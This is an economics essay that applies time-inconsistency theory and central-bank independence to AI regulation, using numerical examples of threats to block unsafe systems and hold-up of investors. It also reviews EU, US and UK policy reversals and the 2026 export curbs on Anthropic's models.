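Low inflation and independence might also have a common cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both reflect opposition to inflation, especially in the financial sector. If he was right, making the central bank independent won't do much to lower inflation in a country where few people object to it. Nagel accepts part of this and lists broad public support among the conditions for independence to work. But he notes that most studies that try to control for such influences still find that independence lowers inflation.

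Posen's argument raises the question of why anyone in government agrees to delegate. The textbook answer is that governments understood their own temptation to inflate and limited their own power to do so. If so, countries with a stronger temptation should have given their central banks more independence. Jakob de Haan and Gert Jan van 't Hag tested this in 1995 and, according to Dziuda and Pflueger, found that independence was unrelated to the size of the employment motive for inflation. Alex Cukierman proposed a more self-interested motive, in which governments that expect to lose office delegate to constrain their successors.

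Dziuda and Pflueger's politicians want only to be re-elected, and they want a tough central bank because it makes an untested challenger look riskier. Their model gives the lowest competence at which voters will keep the incumbent:

lowest acceptable competence = k − √(k² + (θ / (1 + θ))² × σ²)

Average competence is zero, and each point below zero adds a point to unemployment if people expect it. The central banker's weight on inflation is θ, so θ / (1 + θ) is again the share of a shock that she leaves in unemployment. The standard deviation of competence among possible governments is σ. Suppose k is 2, σ is 1 and competence roughly follows a bell curve. With a central banker who shares the public's weight of 0.5, the incumbent wins about 51% of the time. With a θ of 2 the figure is 54%, and with a central banker who cares only about inflation it is 59%. A challenger would prefer a central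 bank that cares only about jobs.

The 7.5-point association with re-election comes from 91 elections and is specific to the strength of the central bank's price-stability mandate. An overall index of independence has no clear relationship with re-election. Leaders were re-elected somewhat less often where the executive had less say over who ran the central bank, as the model predicts, but in the full sample that result is mostly not statistically significant. The association with the mandate is also much weaker before 1979. Dziuda and Pflueger think voters began to worry about supply shocks after the second oil crisis that year, which is plausible, but the result still depends on the period.

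Dziuda and Pflueger then use the arrival of the euro in 1999, which gave its members one central bank with a strong price-stability mandate. Some countries already had such a mandate and others didn't, so the size of the change varied. Leaders' chances of re-election rose more where the mandate became stricter. The four estimates imply a gain of about 9 to 12 percentage points for a change the size of one standard deviation in the earlier sample, but only two are significant at the 5% level. Dziuda and Pflueger acknowledge that the euro arrived alongside structural reforms that might have affected elections.

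A president who wants a tough central banker may still pressure her before an election, as Reagan pressured Volcker. The appointment shapes what people expect after the election, while the pressure is meant to make the economy look better before it. Volcker later recalled being speechless when he heard that the president wanted no interest rate increase before the election, because he wasn't planning one. In the model, the pressure has no effect because the central banker anticipates it and tightens policy to offset it. A real central banker might misjudge the pressure or give in to it.

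Ioannidou and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with the more optimistic side of this theory. If governments wanted the toughest available central banker, we would not expect them to appoint allies whose terms coincide with higher inflation. Perhaps the theory describes rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s better than it describes the wider world since then. Either way, politicians seem to give up power over interest rates when it suits them, and many look for ways to get some of it back.

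### What the argument needs

Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, extends the argument from central banks to other regulators. He argues that delegation makes a politician's promise more believable only if the delegate isn't prone to the same change of mind and the politician has no opportunity to influence the delegate's decisions. Few central banks are fully protected from such influence, but independence seems to help anyway. In practice, they need interference to do the politician more harm than good.

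Either condition matters only if people act on a promise and there is then something to gain from breaking it. Monetary policy may not meet this requirement, for the reasons Blinder and Bibow give. If AI doesn't meet it either, an independent overseer could still be worth having for its patience and expertise, but Kydland and Prescott's argument would not support the case for one.

If AI does pass, the overseer's protection has to last through the equivalent of an oil shock, which might be a foreign rival releasing a much stronger model while the best domestic one is still waiting for approval.

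## Two ways a government's promises about AI can fail

Kydland and Prescott's argument applies to an AI policy only if the policy meets three conditions. It must be the best policy to announce in advance. Developers, businesses or investors must then act on the announcement in a way that they can't easily undo. Once they have acted, the same official, with the same goals, must be able to achieve those goals better by breaking the promise. The promise can be a threat, such as a promise to block unsafe systems. A lot of bad AI policy doesn't meet these conditions. For example, an official who breaks a promise in return for a bribe has acquired a new goal, and a new president who scraps the old one's rules isn't the official who made them.

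Kydland and Prescott use a two-period model to identify what the official leaves out. When she chooses policy for the second period, she takes people's first-period decisions as given, because they have already made them. A planner who chose both periods' policies at the start would include one more term:

(effect of later policy on people's earlier decisions) × (effect of those decisions on society)

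AI policy has no time inconsistency if developers would do the same safety work whatever they expected the government to do later, or if that work made no difference to how dangerous their systems were. In either case, an official loses nothing by doing what is best at each moment. Some developers may do most of the work anyway, out of conviction or fear of lawsuits, so the problem is small in their case.

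AI policy could go wrong in either of the ways shown by two of Kydland and Prescott's examples from outside monetary policy. The government ends up too lenient in their flood plain example, and in their patent example it is tempted to take too much from people who trusted it.

### A threat that fails once businesses depend on the system

In Kydland and Prescott's example, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a certain flood plain, and announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But once there is a town on the plain, levees are worth their cost. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees. One house probably wouldn't be worth protecting, but each builder expects others to build too.

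Bank rescues can follow the same pattern. A government says it will let reckless banks fail, then finds that their failure would hurt so many depositors and firms that a rescue looks better. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation, monetary policy and tax policy as fields where the idea has had a notable impact.

In AI, the equivalent is a threat to block dangerous systems. Suppose a developer gives several hundred businesses early access to a new system, and they reorganise their work around it before an official decides whether to allow a full release. Blocking the system would then hurt all of them.

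Suppose, with invented numbers, that release is worth 10 to the public. The expected harm from release is 12 if the developer skipped the safety work and 1 if it did the work. Blocking the release harms the public by 4, mostly by disrupting businesses that depend on the system. The developer earns 8 from a release, less 3 if it does the safety work.

| | Public's result if the official allows release | Public's result if she blocks it | Developer's profit from release |
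|---|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the safety work | 10 − 12 = −2 | −4 | 8 |
| Developer does the safety work | 10 − 1 = 9 | −4 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

Allowing an unsafe system leaves the public 2 worse off and blocking it leaves the public 4 worse off, so the official allows it. The developer knows she will, so it skips the work and earns 8 instead of 5. The public ends up at −2 when it could have had 9, even though the official chose the better of her two remaining options.

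If the decision instead belongs to an overseer who counts harm at 1.5 times what the public does, she would put the unsafe system's harm at 18 and the value of releasing it at −8, so she would block it. She would put the safe system's harm at only 1.5, so she would allow it. The developer therefore does the work, because it earns 5 by doing so and nothing by skipping it. The public gains 9 by its own weights, and the overseer never has to block anything.

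She is a version of Rogoff's conservative central banker who worries about AI instead of inflation. In this example she does even better than the central banker, who still produced inflation of 1%. A decision to allow or block has only two possible outcomes, so a moderate extra dislike of harm can remove the temptation completely.

### What the result depends on

If blocking cost less than 2, an ordinary official would block the unsafe system, and nobody would need a strict overseer. The cost might be that low if customers could easily switch to a rival's system, or if they had waited for the official's decision before reorganising their work. Kydland and Prescott mention the obvious remedy for the flood plain, a law against building houses there. Similarly, an AI overseer could check the safety work while the developer was still designing the system and few businesses depended on it.

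An ordinary official would also block the system if she recognised that it would do harm of more than 14, so the argument is weaker for catastrophes than one might expect. If an official allows a system that could kill millions of people, the more likely explanation is that she doesn't believe the warnings or cares too little about what happens after she leaves office. An important exception is when officials think that blocking the system would also do enormous harm, by giving a hostile country a decisive military lead. If every number in the example were a thousand times larger, the official would still allow the unsafe system.

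A strict overseer also makes mistakes that an ordinary official wouldn't. Suppose a system is worth 10 and does harm of 10 that no safety work could prevent. The public breaks even if the system is released and loses 4 if it is blocked, so an ordinary official would allow it. The strict overseer counts the harm as 15, which makes release a loss of 5 in her view. That is worse than the loss of 4 from blocking, so she blocks it.

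In this example, an overseer who counted harm at between about 1.17 and 1.4 times the public's weight would decide correctly on both systems. But whoever appointed her would need to know these numbers, and how to choose such a person is a separate problem. An overseer who counted harm at more than 14 times the public's weight would block even the safe version. The developer would have no reason to do the safety work, because its system would be blocked either way. As with central bankers, appointing someone stricter than the public helps, but only up to a point.

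A more detailed rule could avoid this mistake. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, using flood relief as its example, notes that a rule can set out in advance different responses for different circumstances. Such a rule might block systems whose developers had skipped useful safety work and allow those whose remaining harm was unavoidable. The overseer would have to be able to tell these cases apart, which may be hard while the science of testing is unsettled. She would also have to want to apply the rule when the time came.

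The threat to block fails because carrying it out hurts the public. Collecting a fine, by contrast, would cost the developer's customers little or nothing, so an ordinary official would have little reason to waive it. The developer gains only 3 by skipping the work, so a fine of 4 would be enough to make it do the work. Fines don't work if the overseer can't tell that the developer skipped the work, or if the harm is so great that no fine would make the system acceptable to her. Where they do work, they deal with the time inconsistency without a delegate who weighs harm differently from the public.

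### A promise that fails once investors have spent their money

A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, because the monopoly keeps its price high. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend abolishing the patent at that point, since doing so would discourage future inventors. Economists ask how long patents should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of the monopoly.

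Kydland and Prescott were less confident that governments would treat oil investors this way. Writing in 1977, they suspected that companies were holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. People who wanted to tax the oil companies' "excessive" profits argued that the tax wouldn't affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but pointed out that the prospect of more such taxes would reduce investment and therefore future supplies.

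Economists call it hold-up when a government changes the terms after a firm has made an investment it can't withdraw. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a developer spends 6 on training a system that will earn 10 and cost 2 to run. The developer expects a profit of 2. But once it has spent the 6, it will keep the system running for any return above the running costs, so the government can take almost 8 without causing the developer to switch the system off. If the government takes more than 2, the developer loses money overall. A developer that foresees this won't train the system, and the government will have nothing to tax.

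Much of the evidence on hold-up comes from utilities. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the UK to learn what stopped governments from using ordinary administrative powers to take the value of companies' investments. Many systems of regulation performed satisfactorily, as long as something restrained arbitrary official action. Without that restraint, companies didn't make long-term investments. Some countries could provide it only through inflexible rules, and in some cases public ownership may have been the only feasible alternative.

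*Transaction Cost Regulation* (Spiller 2011) explains why utilities are unusually exposed to hold-up. A water company can't dig up its pipes and sell them elsewhere, there is rarely room for many competitors, and nearly every voter pays a water bill. Steel mills are also hard to put to another use, but few voters follow the price of steel.

Spiller gives the example of San Francisco, which agreed in 1882 to pay its water company $2.50 a month for each fire hydrant. The city raised this to $5.00 in 1895 in return for investment in larger pipes and a more extensive system. From 1898, after the company had invested, the city cut the payment in stages to $1.75. In the 1990s the Argentine province of Tucumán acted less directly. It used regulatory decisions, laws, decrees, press releases and letters from the ombudsman to pressure a company that had taken over its water service in 1995, and the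 contract ended two years after the takeover.

Companies sometimes respond before the government acts. Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* describes how Jamaica's government treated the local telephone company after independence in 1962. The company's licence was due to expire in 1966, and the government announced that it wanted different terms, without the assured rate of return, and would grant no more price increases. The parent company stopped investing.

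*Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackmon and Zeckhauser, 1992) explains that a regulator can be tempted in this way without being hostile to investors. To recover what it has spent on a power plant, a company has to charge more than the cost of producing one more unit of electricity, and the higher price puts off some customers. If the regulator cuts the price to that cost, customers gain more than the company loses, so even a regulator who cares equally about both sides has a reason to do it, and one who cares only about customers has a stronger reason. But customers are better off if the regulator can commit to not cutting the price, because otherwise nobody will build the next plant. This case passes the three-part test, since the regulator's goals are the same before and after the company invests.

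American regulators refused to let electricity companies recover some of what they had spent on nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s. Blackmon and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 estimate that these refusals had cost the companies $2–3 billion and might eventually cost $5–6 billion, about 6% of their investment in nuclear plants since 1974. The regulators often said the companies' managers had made imprudent decisions. The regulators may sometimes have been right, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to hold-up.

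### How exposed AI developers are to hold-up

For AI, hold-up would mean a government promises not to seize, tax or restrict a company's systems, then breaks the promise after the company has trained them. A developer can't get back the money it spent on a training run. But it can reuse the chips for other work or rent them out, and it can run a trained system in another country unless export controls prevent it. A water company has neither option. The price of an AI subscription also matters less to most voters than the price of water.

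But governments may care more about controlling the most capable systems than about making them cheap. They might demand priority access or take over a developer altogether. They might also tax companies, especially those that sell much of their output abroad. Spiller notes in the earlier paper that low export prices do nothing for a government's own voters, so a government may impose discriminatory taxes instead, as Jamaica did on bauxite mining.

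According to Blackmon and Zeckhauser, regulators have kept their promises mainly because of the continuing need for new investment. This should protect AI developers reasonably well, because they replace their systems much more often than electricity companies replace power plants. A government that wants the next system has a reason to treat the owner of the current one fairly. The protection disappears if the government believes that one system will permanently settle the competition between countries, or if it plans to build all later systems itself.

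Hold-up leads to too much intervention, and the strict overseer from the flood-plain example could make the problem worse. She would block the system with unavoidable harm of 10 even after its developer had paid to train it. A law could bar her from taxing or seizing systems and let her act only on safety grounds, but she could still use those grounds to restrict systems more often than the public would want.

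Making a regulator independent can help prevent hold-up, but only if the law also limits the regulator's powers. In Spiller's earlier paper, an independent agency protects investors from politicians' short-term interference, but one with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company against the government's wishes. In *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) attribute Britain's success in making commitments to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts.

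Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that independent regulators spread across Europe partly because governments wanted to make more credible commitments when they privatised utilities. This is also an argument from time inconsistency, but those commitments were meant to reassure companies that governments wouldn't interfere too much. This argument doesn't support an overseer whose job is to interfere more than politicians would.

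### Changing course because of new evidence

An official who waits or changes her mind about AI policy may be learning rather than breaking a promise, because officials know little about what future AI systems will do. Kydland and Prescott allow for this by noting that a plan can specify different policies for different events. An official who changes policy when one of those events happens is following the plan.

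In the flood-plain example, the official still expects harm of 12 when she allows the unsafe system. She gives in because so many businesses depend on it that blocking it would cost 4. If new tests had shown that the harm was only 3, she would have had a good reason to change her mind. A reversal is learning if the official's estimate of the harm has changed, and time inconsistency if only the cost of acting on that estimate has changed.

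The value of learning can be large. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 22, which still gives an average of 12. If an official has to decide without knowing which, she will allow the system, and the public will lose 2 on average. If a small trial reveals the harm first, she will allow the system when the harm is 2 and block it when the harm is 22. The public then gains 8 in the first case and loses 4 in the second, an average gain of 2. The information is therefore worth 4, leaving aside any harm from the trial itself.

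Economists disagree about whether learning is a reason to slow AI down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that many industries could adopt while society is still learning about its dangers. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose from a mistake.

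Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the best rate of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they can discover the harms only by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery, so faster adoption is generally better. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use the systems. Some of the most serious dangers may be easier to assess in advance. For example, an overseer can test before a system's release whether it helps people make a biological weapon, and she shouldn't want to find out afterwards.

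In Gans's model, the case for moving faster is stronger if society can later reverse AI adoption. The flood-plain problem makes adoption harder to reverse. In the example with harm of 2 or 22, suppose businesses come to depend on the system during the trial until blocking it would cost the public 13. The official would then allow the system even if she learned that the harm was 22, because a loss of 12 is smaller than a loss of 13. She would make the same decision whatever the trial's results, so the results would be worth nothing.

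Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He asks whether policymakers will still have the power to act by the time they have learned enough, given that the industry will be gaining political influence in the meantime. In the flood-plain case, the official still has the power to act but no longer wants to.

This matters for proposals to delay regulation. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares the power to regulate with a financial option. A regulator can act now or wait until she knows more, and that flexibility is valuable. But an option is worth less if its exercise price keeps rising. For an AI overseer, the equivalent of that price is the damage done by blocking a system, which grows as more businesses come to depend on it. Rinehart also recognises that companies experience the regulator's flexibility as uncertainty. The government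 might use its power after they have invested.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take the growing harm from delay more seriously. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now but to spend heavily on preparing to regulate it well, by hiring experts, testing systems, requiring companies to report what they know and protecting whistleblowers. They think this capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its "decisive window" for a proportionate response. They don't want detailed restrictions yet, partly because regulation is hard to change once in place.

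A government that followed this advice would be announcing a period of learning and using it, so it wouldn't be breaking a promise. But Winter and Bullock also suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a system showing a dangerous ability. These commitments can fail in the same way as the flood-plain promise. By then, businesses may already depend on the system, and the official may look for reasons to say that the event hasn't happened. Preparation makes it harder to deny what the system can do, but it doesn't necessarily make blocking the system less disruptive.

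Preparation could also make hold-up easier. Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more capacity might use it unwisely or to punish its enemies, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They argue that measures such as testing and reporting give officials little to abuse. This seems right, if incomplete, because a developer has much less to fear from a government that knows a lot about its systems than from one that can seize them.

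An official who gives in to temptation will often say that she has learned something, and she may believe it. One way to check is to look at a series of decisions, since a single reversal is very little evidence either way. Nobody can predict which way new evidence will change a well-judged estimate, because an official who knew that next year's tests would reassure her ought to be reassured already. If officials repeatedly conclude that systems are safer than they had thought, just as large numbers of businesses come to depend on them, that dependence probably explains the pattern better than the tests do. Investors should also be suspicious if officials keep discovering new dangers soon after companies have finished paying for their systems.

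### Is there an AI equivalent of surprise inflation?

Surprise inflation works only because people didn't expect it. The flood-plain example has no close equivalent. Once the developer has skipped the safety work, allowing the system is 2 better for the public than blocking it, whether or not anyone expected the official to allow it. Expectations matter earlier, when the developer decides whether to do the work, and only a few companies need to form them. The example also has nothing like the upward spiral of expected and actual inflation.

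A threat also differs from a promise in how hard it is to keep. When people expect zero inflation, the government has to resist the temptation, every year, to surprise them with higher inflation. When developers believe that an official will block unsafe systems, they do the safety work, so she has only safe systems to approve. A reputation for toughness might therefore be easier to maintain in AI oversight than in monetary policy, although an official who never has to block anything also has few chances to show that she would.

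The expectations of the businesses that use AI could upset this. If they trust the overseer to keep developers honest, they have no reason to wait for her decision before reorganising their work around a new system. Once they have reorganised, blocking the system would again be disruptive, and a developer that notices this can skip the safety work. Public trust in the overseer can therefore weaken her threat to block systems, which the trust depends on. Similarly, a government has most to gain from surprise inflation when people trust it to keep inflation low.

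Hold-up is a closer match for surprise inflation. A government can take money only from investors who trusted it enough to invest, just as surprise inflation works only on people who expected prices to be stable. If investors expect the government to break its promise, they don't invest, so the government gains nothing and the public goes without whatever those investors would have built. This damage is harder to measure than inflation, because nobody can count the systems that companies decided not to train. As indirect evidence from another industry, Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. This suggests that companies react strongly to the prospect of new rules, although the case didn't involve a broken promise.

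So the AI problem that most resembles the textbook one is a government that interferes too much, and a strict overseer would not fix that. The case for appointing one has to rest instead on the flood-plain example, in which a government fails to carry out a threat. That case matters in practice only if officials have threatened to block unsafe systems and developers have taken the threat seriously enough to wonder whether officials would follow through.

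## What elected officials have been tempted to do about AI

Since 2024, governments have changed course on AI often enough to give some idea of what tempts them. They have postponed or scrapped safety rules and cracked down on companies without warning. A reversal shows time inconsistency only if the same officials, with the same goals, go back on something that others had already acted on. Most of these reversals don't fully meet that test, though one in Europe comes close.

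### A European deadline that moved

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on certain uses started in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) followed that August. The rules for "high-risk" systems were to come later, most of them in August 2026. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

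On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU's rules for general-purpose and high-risk AI, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* lists Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML among the companies pressing for delay, and some governments wanted one too. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He said in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that these were legal deadlines the Commission had to enforce. But a journalist there pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, had said that week that the Commission would decide the following month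 whether to stop the clock. Companies therefore had reason to doubt Regnier's promise from the day he made it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*, the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. High-risk uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

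The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them, so keeping to the original date would have cost more than legislators had expected. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. An impact assessment would normally have weighed that saving against the harm the rules might have prevented in the meantime, but the Commission didn't carry out a separate one, on the grounds that the changes were technical.

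Much of this looks like time inconsistency. The same Commission ruled out a pause and then proposed one less than five months later. Its goals don't seem to have changed in between, since it had already made cutting the regulatory burden a priority in February 2025. The European Parliament and Council say they want to keep the same level of protection but that applying the rules on time would cost too much. They don't claim that high-risk AI has turned out safer than they thought. The official in the flood-plain example was in the same position when her estimate of the harm stayed at 12 and only the cost of blocking went up.

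Enforcing the rules on time became harder, but it's doubtful that the cause was the same as on the flood plain, where people build houses because they expect levees. The equivalent here would be companies that put off preparing because they expected a delay. That expectation can fulfil itself, because legislators keep the date if nearly every company is prepared and enforcement would disrupt little, but postpone it if few are. Officially, though, standards bodies and national governments are to blame, and a government that hasn't named an authority is probably just slow. Companies do sit on the committees that write European standards, so some of them could have deliberately slowed the work, although nothing in the official explanation suggests it.

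The delay probably reflects mostly legislators learning how long it takes to put such a law into practice, and partly time inconsistency. A better plan would have allowed for late standards. The Commission proposed something similar in November 2025. The high-risk rules would have begun 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. They chose the Commission's two latest dates, as CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked. Companies gained certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready early, and the new deadline has to be more credible to companies than the first one was.

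Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, unless the company significantly changes the design. A later date lets more systems qualify for this exemption and gives companies a reason to launch early. But developers revise AI systems so often that many of these exemptions may not last long.

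The EU loosened only some of its rules. The chief executives had also wanted a pause for general-purpose models, but those rules started on time in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gives companies with existing products four extra months to start marking AI-generated content, rather than the six the Commission had suggested. The EU gave way on hiring software and medical devices but kept to its timetable for the most capable models, which are the ones an AI overseer would mainly deal with.

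### A renamed institute and a missing bill

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) describes the institute as "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years and uses it to show how fragile such bodies are inside government. "Dismantled" may slightly overstate the change, since federal testing continued. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government helped test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in the weeks before release.

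This was a change of government rather than a broken promise. President Trump had never promised to keep the institute, and he had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, which he revoked when he returned to office. But the reason hardly matters to a developer deciding how much to spend on safety. If the company expects the next president to abandon the tests, it will prepare for them less carefully. Long terms and protection from removal help with that problem, and they fit Alex Cukierman's suggestion that governments delegate to constrain their successors. The institute had neither, and no law established it, so the Commerce Secretary could remake it with an announcement.

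In the UK the same party has stayed in power. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2026 the government still hadn't introduced a bill, although Britain had changed prime ministers in the meantime. The government also went on saying that it cared about AI safety. It declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 because, Wallsten notes, it thought the text too weak on governance and security. (The United States declined because it thought the text went too far.)

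The missing bill is hard to explain as time inconsistency. If companies had spent money on safety because they expected a law, they would already have done most of what it required, which would have made it easier to pass. Ministers may have postponed the bill because they wanted to stay close to Washington, or because its costs would come before the next election and its benefits after it. Only the second reason would be short-sighted, and outsiders can't easily tell which one ministers had.

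Wallsten has a different explanation for this kind of retreat. He lists a vetoed California safety bill, the Biden order and a series of international summits whose ambitions shrank, and argues that the deeper problem is a lack of the concepts and evidence officials need to work out what they should be governing, rather than a lack of political will. If that's right, protecting officials from politics won't help much. His explanation is convincing for the summits but less so for the Biden order, which President Trump disagreed with and revoked on his first day back in office.

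### Growth as a reason to go easy

Building data centres and buying chips has accounted for a large share of American economic growth in Trump's second term, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). That gives any president a reason to leave the industry alone. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for more government oversight, Trump told his followers not to "kill the Golden Goose". Share prices slipped the same morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. (A share of growth does exaggerate what a slowdown would cost, since some of the money would have gone into other things.)

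In another post that day, he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also dismissed the safety concerns as a hoax. He wrote that regulation could drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*).

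Trump has resisted AI regulation for most of his presidency, so he wasn't going back on anything here. The growth motive also works differently from the one in monetary policy. Inflation creates jobs only if people didn't expect it, whereas investors build data centres because they expect the government to be lenient. A government that wants the investment does best by promising leniency and then delivering it. Officials therefore face an ordinary trade-off between growth and safety, and they are being short-sighted if they count this year's growth in full and barely count dangers that are several years away.

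Growth could still cause time inconsistency later. Each new data centre makes the economy a little more dependent on AI, which makes a threat to block dangerous systems harder to believe. No single data centre is too important to lose, but many together could be, just as many houses can justify a levee when one cannot. Trump has made no general threat of this kind to go back on, but if a later president made one, people might not believe it.

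A clever president wouldn't solve Kydland and Prescott's problem either, because it arises even when policymakers are intelligent. A president who decides each case on its merits is exercising what they called discretion. As an example of his approach working, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The June curbs on Anthropic

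On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It switched both models off for all customers to comply. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that made federal review of new models voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

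David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that somebody had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. The controls were meant to make the company fix it, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), and a Pentagon official publicly supported them. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the evidence it received was verbal. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that holding every company to that standard would stop nearly all new releases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

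If Sacks is right, the government was mostly responding to new information, a flaw it discovered after the release. If Anthropic is right that rival models could do the same things, the flaw was a poor reason to restrict one company. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing what the officials saw.

It also partly resembles hold-up, because the government changed the terms after Anthropic had paid to train the models. But officials didn't take any of the company's money, and an order that sets up voluntary reviews isn't a promise never to use export controls. Still, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, and that didn't protect it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperating before a release doesn't guarantee how the government will treat them afterwards.

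Favouritism is another possibility, though the treatment of OpenAI counts against it. Associated Press describes an uncomfortable relationship between Anthropic and the administration, in which the Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk. An official who uses safety powers to punish a company she dislikes has acquired a new goal, so this wouldn't be time inconsistency either. But OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal, and both companies called the government's demands excessive. The two rivals have different relationships with the White House and made the same complaint within weeks of each other, which looks more like general caution or unpredictability than a grudge.

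The curbs are also some evidence against the flood-plain story, because the government blocked Fable even though Anthropic described it as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable had been widely available for less than a week, and businesses could still use Anthropic's older models. Few could have reorganised their work around Fable by then, so the disruption from blocking it was probably still small enough for an ordinary official to accept. A government decision about a model that businesses had relied on for a year would be more informative.

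In July officials came under pressure to loosen oversight. The Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related shares fell. Claims Journal reports that officials then sped up work on giving the industry more clarity, including a plan for an independent regulator. Sacks, who had defended the curbs in June, now suggested that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. His positions may be consistent, since someone can want a company to fix a known flaw without wanting the government to approve models in advance. Still, a rival's release is the closest thing AI has to an oil shock, and this one tested the government's resolve within a few weeks.

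Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has accused the administration of a "credibility gap". Economists use "credibility" more narrowly, to mean whether people expect a government to do what it has said. The directive came ten days after the voluntary framework, which gives his accusation some support even in that narrower sense.

### A levy on AI stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy on the stock of AI companies. This would be closer to textbook hold-up than anything the administration has done. The stock's value comes largely from systems the companies have already built and research they have already paid for, and a one-time levy couldn't undo that spending.

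But Sanders hasn't promised investors that he would leave their shares alone, and he doesn't run the government. If a future Congress passed his levy, it would reflect a change in who holds power. There are also respectable reasons to want the public to share in the profits from AI, and a levy that companies could foresee before investing would do much less damage than a surprise one. Still, Kydland and Prescott's point about oil companies applies, because investors who think such a levy is likely will invest less now, even if Congress never passes one.

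### What voters want

A politician who controls interest rates is supposed to be tempted because voters reward her for extra jobs before the inflation arrives. But American voters seem to want their politicians to be more careful about AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Schwartz reports that nearly half of respondents to a Gallup poll in March strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area.

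Officials who worry less than the public does pose a different problem from time inconsistency, and the difference matters for the case for a conservative delegate. In the flood-plain example, the unsafe system was worth 10 and did harm of 12. An official who weighed harm as the public does would block the system if she could do so before any business depended on it, because releasing it loses 2 and blocking it at that stage loses nothing. An official who gave harm half the public's weight would count it as 6 and release the system for a gain of 4. Her choice doesn't depend on an announcement, on anyone's reliance or on a change of mind.

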